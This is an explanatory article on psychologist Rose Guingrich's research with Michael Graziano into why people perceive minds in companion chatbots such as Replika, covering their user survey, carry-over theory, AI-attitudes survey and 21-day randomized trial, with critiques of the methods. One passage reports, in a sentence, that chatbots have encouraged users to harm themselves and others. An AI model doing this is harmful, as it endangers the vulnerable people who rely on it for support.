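# Rose Guingrich: career and research on AI companions

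## Education and training in Michael Graziano's lab

Rose E. Guingrich is a psychology researcher who studies why people see minds in AI chatbots and how that affects the way they treat one another. She trained at Princeton University under the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, her regular co-author. Her most substantial experiment is a trial of Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend, confidant or partner. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), she and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall change in people's social lives, though participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. Most earlier studies of that length had no control group. According to Science Friday, an American radio programme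 that had Guingrich on as a guest, roughly half a billion people have downloaded a chatbot for emotional and social support.

### The route into the field

Guingrich came to AI partly through the humanities. As a psychology undergraduate, she took courses in comparative literature and philosophy about self-perception and what different cultures count as a person. In 2019 she chose a course in anthropology and religious studies about AI and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. The readings ranged from Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, whose hero has to tell androids from people, to religious manifestos about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence.

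In *Meet our Princeton University Graduate Fellows*, an interview with All Tech Is Human, a network for people who work on responsible technology, Guingrich recalls that the course made her wonder how humanlike AI would change people's ideas of a "person" and a "self", and whether it would alter how they treated each other. She also sensed that AI would develop too quickly for policy to keep up. So she decided to study human-AI interaction in a PhD, hoping that an early start would give policymakers some research to work from. She gave the interview after ChatGPT had made the speed of AI development obvious to everybody, and hindsight may have influenced her account a little. But the concern with how people treat each other recurs in her later experiments.

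The interview shows only that Guingrich was an undergraduate in 2019. Her undergraduate university, the year of her degree and the year she began her PhD are missing from the interview, from her speaker's biography at Princeton, and from *AI Companions*, a podcast interview summary by PRISM, a group that works on machine consciousness. The description of Our Lives With Bots, the podcast Guingrich hosts with Angy Watson, lists the two hosts' degrees together, in psychology, artificial intelligence and ethics, without specifying who holds which.

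### The doctorate and its funding

Guingrich's doctoral programme was in Psychology and Social Policy. Her affiliations on the Replika trial were Princeton's psychology department and its School of Public and International Affairs, which teaches public policy. The combination suited her reason for choosing a PhD, which was that she expected policy to lag behind the technology.

Guingrich told All Tech Is Human that when she started, she was the only student in her department working on the psychology of human-AI interaction. She had to look outside the department to learn the basics of the field, and found few accessible teaching materials and little space for discussion. Helping to provide these became one of her goals, and her search led her to a fellowship at All Tech Is Human. She probably became less isolated over time, at least within the lab. The Princeton page *Rachel Metzgar* describes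 Metzgar's doctorate in the same lab on consciousness, Graziano's theory of it, and human-AI interaction.

A Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government's main funder of basic science outside medicine, supported part of this work. It is unclear whether Guingrich still holds the fellowship. All Tech Is Human describes it as past, but PRISM describes it as current on a page that cites a 2025 report. Princeton University also called her "an NSF Fellow" in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), its notice for a talk she gave on 28 October 2025. None of the three sources gives the years of the award.

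All three could be right under the fellowship's rules. According to UC Merced's *Five Students Earn NSF Graduate Research Fellowships* (2022), a notice about other winners, the fellowship lasts five years but pays for only three of them, so a student can still be a fellow after the stipend ends. "NSF Fellow" may also be a title that stayed in a biography after the term ended. The safest reading is that Guingrich held the award for some of her doctorate, and that Princeton still described her as a fellow in October 2025. In 2022, about 16% of more than 12,000 applicants won the fellowship.

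Princeton's Data-Driven Social Science Initiative and Program in Cognitive Science funded the trial. The 155 participants who finished each earned $110 in base pay, so base pay for this group came to about $17,000 before weekly bonuses. Guingrich and Graziano designed the study and wrote the paper together, and Guingrich collected and analysed the data. Both researchers declared no competing interests.

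### Graziano and attention schema theory

Michael Graziano is a professor of psychology and neuroscience at Princeton, where he earned his degrees. He also writes novels and composes music (Bordonaro, 2025, *Neuroscientist Christina Kim ’11 Is Mapping the Brain for Better Therapies*). Graziano Lab's *People* page lists Guingrich as a graduate student, but it may be out of date, because it also lists Metzgar, who has since graduated, as a student.

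Graziano developed attention schema theory, an account of why people believe they are conscious. He set it out at length in the book *Consciousness and the Social Brain* (2013) and has returned to it in later papers. His lab studies the brain mechanisms of consciousness, and the theory connects that work to research on chatbot companions.

Graziano's theory begins with attention, which he treats as a mechanical process. The senses deliver far more information than a brain can handle in depth, so signals compete, and the winners get most of the processing. When someone looks for keys on a cluttered table, for example, the brain boosts the signals from whatever looks like a key.

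Graziano proposes that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, which he calls the attention schema. Attention would be hard to control well without such a model. The brain moves an arm in a similar way, with the help of a body schema, a constantly updated, rough model of where the limbs are and what they are doing. The body schema contains nothing about muscle fibres, and it can be wrong, as when people who have lost an arm still feel it.

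This model leaves out neurons and competing signals, because the brain can direct attention without information about them. It represents attention in a simplified form, as an inner presence with no physical substance that can take hold of an apple or a memory. People can report only what their brains have information about, so a person who looks inward describes what is in the model and sincerely says that they have a subjective awareness of the apple. They feel sure because nothing in the model marks it as a simplification.

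Graziano argues that the brain models the attention of others as well as its own, in the same simplified terms, and so perceives them as aware. This is the important step for Guingrich's subject. Modelling attention is useful because what other people are attending to is a good guide to what they will do. A driver who sees a pedestrian staring at a phone near the kerb, for example, slows down. The perception of awareness arises fast, and knowing better does not stop it. A ventriloquist's audience knows that the puppet is cloth and wood but still has the impression that it is looking around and thinking. Graziano has used an orangutan puppet, Kevin, to make the point in public, and the lab lists Kevin among its members.

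If this is right, people's brains use cues to construct the consciousness they see in others. PRISM summarizes Graziano's view as a theory of consciousness "as a social construct", which is fair shorthand as long as it isn't taken to mean a convention that societies agree on. The construction happens in individual brains, mostly without any decision. A chatbot that answers at once, remembers a bad day at work and asks how the evening went gives many of these cues, so the theory predicts that many users will perceive some awareness in it, whether or not it has any.

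The theory separates that perception from the machine's actual state. In a 2017 paper on engineering artificial consciousness, Graziano argued that a machine that had its own model of attention and applied it to itself and others would believe it was conscious in the same sense that people do. On this account, a chatbot without such a model would not believe this, but the person typing to it could still get the impression that it was conscious. Guingrich studies that impression. According to PRISM, she holds that people can and do perceive AI as conscious, and that this has social and ethical consequences that researchers can measure without first determining whether the AI is conscious.

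Many philosophers object that attention schema theory explains why a brain would claim to have experiences but not the experiences themselves. Graziano replies that the claim, and the certainty behind it, are what need explaining. Guingrich's findings do not depend on who is right. Guingrich and Graziano draw on the 2013 book for two fairly modest points: that people's judgements about consciousness are worth measuring, and that people look for consciousness in others partly to connect with them. Other psychologists had reached similar views in other ways, and the Replika trial does not test whether brains contain an attention schema. The theory is better seen as the reason this lab took up the question. It also underlies Guingrich's idea that habits formed with a humanlike AI can carry over to interactions with people.

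### Companion chatbots, anthropomorphism and mind perception

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI program designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika is the standard example. A user gives the character a name and a look, then types to it about anything, and over weeks the exchange can come to resemble a friendship, a mentorship or a romance. Guingrich and Graziano cite an earlier study by Marita Skjuve and colleagues, which followed new Replika users for twelve weeks and found that the relationships formed gradually, much as human ones do. Replika's user base grew by 35% during the COVID pandemic.

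Companion chatbots existed for decades before large language models made them convincing. These models, which underlie ChatGPT, learn to produce text from enormous quantities of human writing. Guingrich told Scientific American that companion chatbots built on them are "definitely more humanlike". People now also turn to general-purpose assistants for company, so the category is less clearly defined.

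Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, including mental states, to something that is not human. A Replika user who feels that the chatbot missed them over the weekend is anthropomorphizing it. People anthropomorphized things before chatbots existed, and they can do it without being fooled. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued from a series of experiments that people treat computers as social actors, applying the same manners and expectations they use with each other.

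Mind perception is the narrower judgement that another being has a mind. Since work by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner in 2007, psychologists have usually measured it along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). A user might rate Replika high on agency and low on experience, believing that it remembers their birthday and plans what to say next but has never felt hungry. Some researchers, including Guingrich and Graziano, add consciousness as a third dimension. In the trial, Guingrich and Graziano measured anthropomorphism with 22 questions from four existing scales, each answered from 1 to 7.

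| Scale | Questions | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 6 | Whether Replika can feel pain, fear, hunger, love, anger and pleasure |
| Agency | 5 | Whether it can plan, remember, control itself, and act morally or immorally |
| Consciousness | 4 | Whether it is conscious of itself, of the user and of the world, and understands that the user is conscious |
| Human likeness | 7 | Where it falls between pairs such as fake and natural, machinelike and humanlike, dead and alive |

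Guingrich and Graziano averaged the scales into one score, so a participant can score well above the minimum without believing that the chatbot is conscious. Someone who agrees that Replika can feel pain is making a bold claim about its inner life, but someone who agrees that it can remember may only mean, accurately, that the software stores facts from earlier chats. Calling it "responsive" rather than "apathetic" hardly requires any view about whether it has a mind. A high score shows that someone finds Replika humanlike in several ways, but identifying those ways requires the separate scales.

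Psychologists have proposed that people see minds in things to understand what another being is like, to predict what it will do, or to have someone to connect with. Prediction is the motive closest to attention schema theory, but researchers have studied the wish for connection more in work on gadgets and robots. In 2008, Nicholas Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people anthropomorphized technological gadgets more. Loneliness may be the wrong measure of the wish for connection, though, because people who have been lonely for a long time can come to distrust others and stop seeking them out. When Jennifer Bartz and colleagues revisited Epley's work in 2016, they found that attachment anxiety, roughly the fear that people one is close to will pull away, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

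## First studies of how people see minds in chatbots, 2023 to 2025

Epley and Bartz studied who sees a mind in a gadget. Guingrich's first papers with Graziano are about whether people who do so feel better or worse off socially, and whether they start to treat other people differently.

### A survey of Replika users and non-users

For *Chatbots as Social Companions* (2023), Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users and 135 non-users in January and February 2023. They found the users through Reddit's Replika forum, which had about 60,000 members, and the non-users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. About 70% of the users were men, compared with 42% of the non-users. They released the paper as a preprint that November, and it later became a chapter in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*.

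Users rated how their relationship with Replika had affected their social interactions, relationships with family and friends, and self-esteem, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). The researchers averaged each user's answers into a social health score. Non-users read a description of Replika with pictures of the app, then answered the same questions about an imagined relationship with it. Both groups also rated Replika for experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness, using much the same questions as the later trial. In this study, the researchers kept those four scores separate.

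Users gave average ratings of 5.16 for social interactions, 4.84 for family and friends, and 5.57 for self-esteem. Non-users gave 3.86, 3.80 and 4.15. Guingrich and Graziano overstate this difference when they write in their abstract that non-users viewed these relationships as harmful. The non-users' averages were all within a quarter of a point of the neutral 4, and their self-esteem average was slightly positive. Even among users, 4 was the most common answer for social interactions and for family and friends.

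The groups were much further apart on what they wanted chatbots to become. Users were comfortable with the idea of Replika developing real emotions (5.46 out of 7) and thought it would be good if it became a living being (5.69). Non-users rated these ideas 3.05 and 2.78. Users were lukewarm about depending heavily on the chatbot (3.91), and non-users were strongly against it (2.29).

In their written answers, 82% of users had only good things to say. One wrote that looking after a Replika had probably prevented suicide twice. A woman with complex post-traumatic stress disorder wrote that it had made her a better communicator and helped her recover from sexual trauma. Another user wrote that the chatbot was a sometimes painful reminder of what human contact was like. Among non-users, 30.5% were entirely negative and 25% were entirely positive. One thought such relationships were "for people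 with few social skills who cannot make real friends."

Guingrich and Graziano had considered two ways that seeing a mind in Replika might relate to these opinions. People might find a chatbot more disturbing the more human it seemed, partly because of the uncanny valley, the unease that people report when a robot or an animated face is almost human. Or they might find it better company. The table gives each group's average ratings of Replika and the correlation between each rating and the social health score. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

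| Rating of Replika | Users' average | Non-users' average | Correlation with social health, users | Correlation with social health, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | 4.33 | 2.99 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Consciousness | 4.00 | 3.01 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Experience | 3.60 | 1.96 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Agency | 3.61 | 3.91 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Replika users who saw more of a mind in the chatbot reported more social benefit, and non-users who saw more of a mind in it expected more. Users rated Replika higher than non-users did on every measure except agency, where the difference was not statistically significant.

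Among users, human likeness alone accounted for 26% of the variation in social health scores, consciousness for 18%, experience for 17% and agency for 9%. These figures overlap, so when Guingrich and Graziano put all four ratings into one statistical model, it still explained only 26%. Removing human likeness cut that to 17%, while removing any one of the others made almost no difference. Once they knew how humanlike a user found Replika, the user's rating of its consciousness barely helped them predict the social health score. They suggest that human likeness may be the broader idea, or just easier to rate. Another possibility is that people who were fond of their Replika rated it highly on everything.

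### Self-selection and dependence

The survey could have reached mostly contented users even if Replika had harmed many of the people who tried it. People who felt worse because of the app had probably stopped using it and were unlikely to be reading a Replika forum in early 2023. Users who had kept their Replika longer rated it as slightly more beneficial, but that could mean either that the benefits grow or that unhappy users leave. The survey also relied entirely on users' own judgments of their social lives.

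Replika's users may also be unusual among chatbot users. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) includes a survey of highly engaged users of Replika and ChatGPT, in which the Replika users generally viewed AI more positively and the ChatGPT users were more cautious. This difference matters more now that many people besides enthusiasts use AI for companionship. According to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 27% of American adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, and 31% of that group consider their chatbot a friend.

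The correlation between human likeness and social benefit was almost as strong among non-users as among users, though non-users had no relationship with Replika and so were reporting only an expected benefit. Guingrich and Graziano take the shared pattern as a sign that some people are more disposed than others to see humanness in machines, which may be right. But the pattern also makes the users' correlation poor evidence that seeing a mind in Replika *produces* a benefit, since some users may have been reporting an expectation too. The researchers also mention need as an explanation: "those who see human, see human because they need to."

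They also cite researchers who reached gloomier conclusions about the same app. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed posts about mental health on a companion chatbot forum and concluded that emotional dependence could do harm, even when users also benefited. Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users and found that socially vulnerable people became attached when they saw the chatbot as supportive. In a separate survey, Pentina, Xie and a colleague inferred that addiction to chatbots could lead people to replace important human relationships. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had argued in 2010 that artificial relationships take time away from human ones.

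In 2023, after Italy imposed sanctions on Replika over children's possible exposure to sexual content, its maker, Luka, removed all such content from the app. Chatbots that had been romantic partners began to call their users' advances distasteful. Some users were so attached to their chatbots that the change felt like a real breakup.

Guingrich and Graziano answer that Bryson assumes the user has human relationships to lose. Someone isolated by trauma or social anxiety may have few, and could practise with a chatbot until dealing with people becomes easier. They point out that no user in their sample called the relationship very harmful, and that users' lack of enthusiasm for dependence suggests some awareness of the risk. They concede that chatbots have encouraged people to harm themselves and others. They propose that a companion chatbot encourage its user to seek out real people once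 it has met some of the user's social needs.

The argument about isolated users is plausible, but the survey can't support it because Guingrich and Graziano didn't measure how good users' relationships were before Replika. The absence of "very harmful" answers is also expected in a forum of people who had stayed with Replika. Their better answer was to admit that their data were self-reported, self-selected and correlational, and to plan the randomized trial they later ran.

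### From perceiving a mind to changed behaviour

Guingrich and Graziano's next paper, *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Frontiers in Psychology* in March 2024. They argue that the way people treat a humanlike AI can change how they go on to treat each other, which they call a carry-over effect. The paper reviews other researchers' work on chatbots, voice assistants and social robots, and contains no new data.

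Guingrich and Graziano start their argument from the claim that humanlike features lead people to see a mind almost automatically. In one experiment they cite, 134 German speakers saw either a text chatbot or a robot with a woman's face. The researchers described each as running on either a simple algorithm or a complex one capable of empathy. Participants attributed more of a mind to the robot, whichever description they had read.

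Guingrich and Graziano then propose that seeing a mind in something activates a schema, a mental model that people use to make sense of it and decide how to act towards it. A person's schema for other minds comes partly from their own mind, so they assume, for example, that a friend's disappointment feels roughly like theirs. If a chatbot seems conscious in a humanlike way, its user applies the same schema and social habits to it. Because the user also relies on these habits with people, changes to them carry over to those interactions.

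An experiment by John Velez and colleagues is the closest thing in the article to a direct test. In it, 184 people played a video game with a partner and then had a chance to be generous to a stranger in a money-exchange game. Participants who believed their helpful partner was human were more generous to the stranger. Those who believed it was a computer expected less from the stranger and gave less.

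This suggests that beliefs about a partner's mind affect how people treat the next person they meet. But the participants who passed the kindness on thought they had been playing with a human, whereas Guingrich asks about people who know that Replika is software and still see a mind in it. Guingrich and Graziano reasonably suggest that modern AI might activate the human schema even though an old game character did not, but the experiment did not test this.

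Their other main evidence comes from families with voice assistants. Researchers who followed 18 families for an average of 58 weeks found that children who gave loud, aggressive commands to Google's assistant often used the same tone with friends and relatives. One parent said of a son who shouted when ignored, "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too." Children aged five to seven in these families believed that the device had thoughts and feelings. But the parent's explanation is that shouting had worked, and a child could learn that from a machine without thinking it was conscious.

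### Practice and relief

Doing something with an AI could carry over by making a person do it more with other people, which Guingrich and Graziano call practice, or less, which they call relief. They illustrate both with an angry user.

As an example of relief, suppose someone comes home furious with their manager and insults a chatbot for twenty minutes. It responds intelligently to every insult, which is more satisfying than shouting at a wall. The anger passes, and dinner with the family is peaceful. Over the following months, the person comes to rely on these sessions and loses their temper with people less often.

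To illustrate practice, suppose the same person sends the same insults, and the chatbot stays polite whatever they call it. The user gets used to abusing something that talks like a person without anyone being hurt or walking out, and becomes more likely to do it elsewhere. A few months later, they are snapping at their partner too. Practice can also be benign, as when someone who gets used to telling a chatbot about their feelings finds it easier to tell a friend.

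Guingrich and Graziano think practice is more likely than relief. Others have favored relief. The designer Michal Luria built a cushion that vibrates when someone pokes it with a sharp tool. It shakes harder with each new tool until they all fall out. Luria also proposed more humanlike versions, including a robotic bust that reacts with pain to thrown knives. The idea was that a target that reacts gives more relief than one that doesn't. But psychologists who study catharsis have found that venting anger does not reduce later aggression and can increase it. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that encouraging people, especially children, to mistreat AI is a bad idea.

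That is sensible advice, though the evidence for it is indirect. They cite no experiment that measured how adults treated people after abusing a chatbot. The two terms also describe only the direction of a change. If a user became ruder to people after months of insulting a chatbot, that would count as practice whether it came from seeing a mind in the chatbot or from habit. Testing the theory therefore requires measuring perceived mind as well as behaviour.

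Other work gives some support to the idea that people's treatment of AIs carries over to other people, but complicates the hope that practice with chatbots will improve how people treat each other. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to new groups, calls a similar idea "moral spillover" and notes that researchers often use AIs to improve how people treat other humans. In *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, Dolan (2025) describes experiments with emotionally intelligent robots and virtual assistants. Participants came to see the machines as more humanlike, but they could also come to see other people as less human, and were then more likely to mistreat them. If the finding holds for companion chatbots, a warm and considerate one could still make its users treat people worse, even if they never practiced unkindness on it.

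### Why Guingrich studies perceived consciousness

Guingrich and Graziano explicitly take no position on whether AI is conscious. Scientists disagree about what consciousness is and how brains produce it, so research that had to settle the question first might never begin. But believing that a chatbot is conscious can affect how a user behaves, whether or not the belief is true.

According to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), two-thirds of the people Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed thought that tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. PRISM reports that Guingrich expects more people to see consciousness in AI once humanoid robots are common.

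Guingrich and Graziano's policy proposals also do not depend on the answer to that question. They think laws against abusing chatbots have no chance of passing, and would rather regulate the products. A chatbot could, for example, decline to respond to abuse. Siri used to answer a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could", and after complaints Apple changed the reply to "I will not respond to that". They also suggest an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require companies to test the psychological effects of a new AI before releasing it widely.

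Studying only the effects on people, however, misses any harm to the chatbot itself. If a chatbot could suffer, cruelty to it would be wrong even if the user treated everyone else well. Kant's account of cruelty to animals has the same weakness. He held that such cruelty was wrong because it hardens people towards each other, which leaves out the harm to the animal. Guingrich and Graziano do say that moral protection for AI is worth considering, but their reasons concern the people who use it. Those reasons might justify considerable protection for an unconscious system with a pleasant manner but would justify none for a conscious system with no face or conversation.

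In an experiment that Guingrich and Graziano cite, Jaime Banks gave 469 people standard psychological tests of whether they treated a character as having a mind. Some of the characters were robots. People implicitly attributed minds to the humanlike ones, but this did not correlate with their answers when asked directly whether the character had a mind. If implicit perception drives behaviour, direct questions like those in the Replika survey may not capture it. In that survey, perceived consciousness also had no predictive value beyond that of human likeness. These findings weaken the case for singling out consciousness among the things people perceive, though they don't undermine the decision to study those perceptions.

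### American attitudes to AI in June 2023

A general fear of AI was one reason to expect people to dislike humanlike chatbots. In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, published in the *Journal of Technology in Behavioral Science* in 2025, Guingrich and Graziano looked at how widespread that fear was. "P(doom)" is slang among AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. Guingrich and Graziano use it more loosely, for extreme negative attitudes such as the worry that AI will take over the world.

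The researchers recruited 402 American residents through Prolific in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, as Hedrih reported in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026). They randomly assigned some participants to chat with ChatGPT, Replika or a similar companion called Anima for at least ten minutes before the survey, while the rest went straight to the questions. Participants rated their agreement with statements about AI that the researchers had written. They also filled in established questionnaires on personality, loneliness, self-esteem, social skills and how much they liked engaging with technology.

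Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and participants overall agreed somewhat more with positive statements about AI than with negative ones. But on balance they disagreed that chatbots, voice assistants or robots would make good social companions, though opinion was fairly evenly spread. They were divided over whether AI should have moral rights.

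OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consulting firm's summary of the paper and a weak source, reports that the ten-minute chat had no significant effect on attitudes, except that people who had just used a chatbot were less interested in talking to another. It also reports that participants' agreement that AI can have a positive impact on society averaged 5.29 out of 7, and their agreement that it can have a negative one averaged 5.06. If these figures are right, many participants agreed with both statements, so "optimism" overstates their view.

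People who were more agreeable, more comfortable with technology and in better social health tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably, while lonelier and more neurotic people tended to view it less favourably. This is slightly at odds with the hope that companion chatbots will help isolated people, although someone can distrust what AI will do to society and still enjoy talking to it. These are correlations, so they do not show that loneliness makes people wary of AI.

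Guingrich and Graziano describe the sample as representative of Americans online, but the results may lean towards optimism. People who take paid surveys on a website are probably more comfortable with technology than average, and participants who were more comfortable with technology tended to have more favourable views. The statements also did not measure how likely participants thought an outcome was. Someone who disagrees with "I worry that AI will take over the world" might put the chance at zero or at 10%, and some AI researchers who are alarmed about the risk also put it at 10%.

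Guingrich and Graziano's survey dates from June 2023, and later evidence is more negative. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. Only 16% thought that AI would have a positive impact on society, according to Boing Boing's *Americans increasingly hate AI, but love chatting with it*, although almost half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. The two surveys' questions and sampling differ too much to measure the change exactly. Younger people in the Pew survey were more negative, and most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants were between 25 and 44, so an older sample is unlikely to explain Pew's more negative result.

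P(doom) has since become a public topic. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post set off an online panic as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

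## The 21-day trial of a companion chatbot, 2025

The survey of Replika users could not separate Replika's effects on people from differences in who keeps using it. In their 2025 trial, Guingrich and Graziano randomly chose which participants got the chatbot. The proceedings of that year's AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) contain a one-page abstract, and the full paper is a preprint.

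### Design and daily checks

Guingrich and Graziano recruited the 183 participants, aged 18 to 72, through Prolific. The Replika group could chat about whatever they liked, while the control group played three *New York Times* word games (Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword). Participants in both groups typed words by themselves in an app that rewarded them for coming back and advertised a subscription. Any difference between the groups was therefore more likely to come from talking with the chatbot than from spending ten minutes a day on a phone.

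Participants filled in surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Guingrich also interviewed them over Zoom on the first and last days, asking about their close relationships, whether their social needs were met and what would improve their social lives. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each day's session and uploaded them weekly, and Guingrich checked every one within 12 hours. Anyone whose screenshots failed had a day to send better ones. People who did the task on fewer than four days in a week risked being removed from the study, while those who did it on all seven earned a $10 bonus. On average, participants did their task 6.6 days a week. Of the 155 who finished, 78 had used Replika and 77 had played the games.

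The surveys included a standard 20-question loneliness scale and 18 questions on social health, such as whether people felt they belonged in their community. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to "right now", and the average of these three ratings measured their desire to socially connect. As in the earlier survey, they rated the effect on their social interactions and on their relationships with family and friends from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

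Guingrich and Graziano scored those last two answers in two ways. The *magnitude* of social impact is the average distance from 4, so a 2 (moderately harmful) and a 6 (moderately helpful) both count as 2. The *directional* score is the plain average, which distinguishes harm from help.

They preregistered seven hypotheses, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. The table shows the results, alongside those of the same test for the word games. The figures for H1 to H3 are correlations.

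| Hypothesis | Replika group | Word-game group |
|---|---|---|
| H1. Lonelier people anthropomorphize the chatbot more | Not supported (0.03) | No relationship (-0.04) |
| H2. People with more desire to connect anthropomorphize it more | Supported (0.40) | No significant relationship (0.07) |
| H3. People who anthropomorphize it more report more social impact | Supported (0.52) | Also significant, but weaker (0.33) |
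| H4. People who anthropomorphize it more show greater changes in social health | Not supported | No significant relationship |
| H5. Anthropomorphism mediates between desire to connect and social impact | Supported (indirect effect 0.16) | Not significant (0.02) |
| H6. Vulnerable people report more social impact | Not supported | No significant difference |
| H7. The chatbot is no more habit-forming than the games | 22% continued afterwards | 62% continued afterwards |

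### Differences between the groups

The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported social impact in any survey. Desire to connect was significantly higher in the Replika group than in the word-game group on day 7, with averages of 1.95 and 1.46, and on day 14, with averages of 1.94 and 1.49, but the difference was not significant on day 21.

Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a rise in the desire to connect with other people. That may be right, but the paper gives no averages for day 1, so the gap could also have opened because the word-game players wanted company less. The three questions also don't mention other people, so someone who wanted "company" halfway through the trial might have been happy to get it from Replika.

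The lack of an overall effect is the trial's best-supported result because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and will usually miss anything much smaller. The trial is therefore good evidence that ten minutes a day with Replika does not greatly change the average person's social life within three weeks, but weak evidence against a small benefit or harm.

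### Who found Replika humanlike

People who wanted company on day 1 later saw Replika as more humanlike, while people who were merely lonely did not. This fits Bartz's doubts about loneliness as a predictor, and Guingrich and Graziano think it may also explain some of Epley's results. In one of Epley's experiments, people who were told they would probably end up alone saw more of a mind in technology, possibly because the news made them want company.

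The researchers also looked for the best predictors of anthropomorphism among 29 characteristics measured on day 1. One statistical model kept 20 of them and accounted for 75% of the variation, but with only 78 people, a model that large is bound to fit some noise. A more cautious method kept six and accounted for 35%. Desire to connect was the only predictor in both models that wasn't about people's views of AI. In the cautious model, it had the smallest coefficient of the six (0.03), compared with 0.25 for a favourable personal attitude to AI. The scales differ, so the coefficients are not strictly comparable, but what people already thought of AI seems to have mattered a good deal.

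### Reported impact and measured social health

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike mostly thought it had helped them. By day 21, anthropomorphism correlated at 0.71 with the directional score, more strongly than with magnitude. One likely reason is that some of the people who found Replika least humanlike thought it had done them a little harm, which adds to the magnitude score but lowers the directional one.

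People who found Replika humanlike said it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores did not show significantly greater satisfaction with those relationships, or with their friendships and sense of belonging, than other participants' scores did. The benefits may have been too small or too recent to register on a general questionnaire, or people who enjoyed Replika may have credited it with benefits it had not produced. The test also did not quite match H4, which was about changes in social health. Guingrich and Graziano correlated average levels, which depend heavily on how good someone's social life was to begin with.

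The result for vulnerable people has a similar weakness. The researchers used mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health to sort the Replika group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people. The two subgroups reported impacts of similar magnitude. But magnitude doesn't show whether an impact was good or bad, so this test would have shown no difference if Replika had harmed the more vulnerable people as much as it helped the others.

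### The mediation calculation

Guingrich and Graziano's main claim is that anthropomorphism links the first of these findings to the second: people who want company see Replika as more humanlike, and because they do, it affects their social lives more. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the relationship between two variables into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't. The arithmetic is short:

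- One extra point of desire to connect went with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism.
- One extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 points more social impact, among people with the same desire to connect.
- Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16.
- The direct effect, which bypasses anthropomorphism, was 0.13, so the total was 0.16 + 0.13 = 0.29.

These estimates appear to be in points on the original scales. If so, a participant who wanted company "quite a bit" (4) would score about 1.1 points higher on anthropomorphism than one who wanted it "a little" (2). That difference would in turn raise their social impact score, which runs from 0 to 3, by about 0.3 points.

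Guingrich and Graziano report that the indirect effect is 57% of the total, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. The rounded figures give about 55%. Both percentages are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.03 to 0.33.

These results don't establish that anthropomorphism caused the social impact. The study randomly assigned participants to use Replika, but not to see it as humanlike. Those who did may have differed from the rest in many other ways, such as being more enthusiastic about the study. The causation could also run the other way. Someone who gets on better with their sister after talking things over with Replika may start to think of it as more of a person. The study measured desire to connect first, on day 1, but measured anthropomorphism and social impact in the same surveys.

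The results from the word-game group are a specific reason for doubt. Some members attributed mental states to the games, perhaps as if they were playing against an opponent, and one extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.31 points more social impact, almost exactly as in the Replika group. Attributing a mind to a word game probably does little for family relationships. A simpler explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything, which would produce part of the correlation in both groups. Wanting company predicted anthropomorphism, the first step of the mediation, only in the Replika group. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the mediation is specific to the chatbot, but they report no test of whether the two indirect effects differ.

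A stronger test would randomize how humanlike the chatbot is. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. People who got the warmer versions became more attached to the AI, saw it as more of a friend, and were more inclined to think that AI seems conscious. There was no clear difference in their social health, with an estimated effect of 0.04 standard deviations (confidence interval -0.02 to 0.10).

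That fits the failure of H4 and counts against the idea that a more humanlike chatbot affects its users' social lives more, for better or worse, at least within a month. It doesn't settle whether such users *believe* their relationships have changed, which H3 and H5 addressed.

### The "cause for concern"

The preprint's abstract ends with the observation that the desire to connect is rising and that "this finding may be cause for concern". The abstract in the conference proceedings omits this sentence. The conclusion is odd, since the people most affected mostly reported that Replika had helped them.

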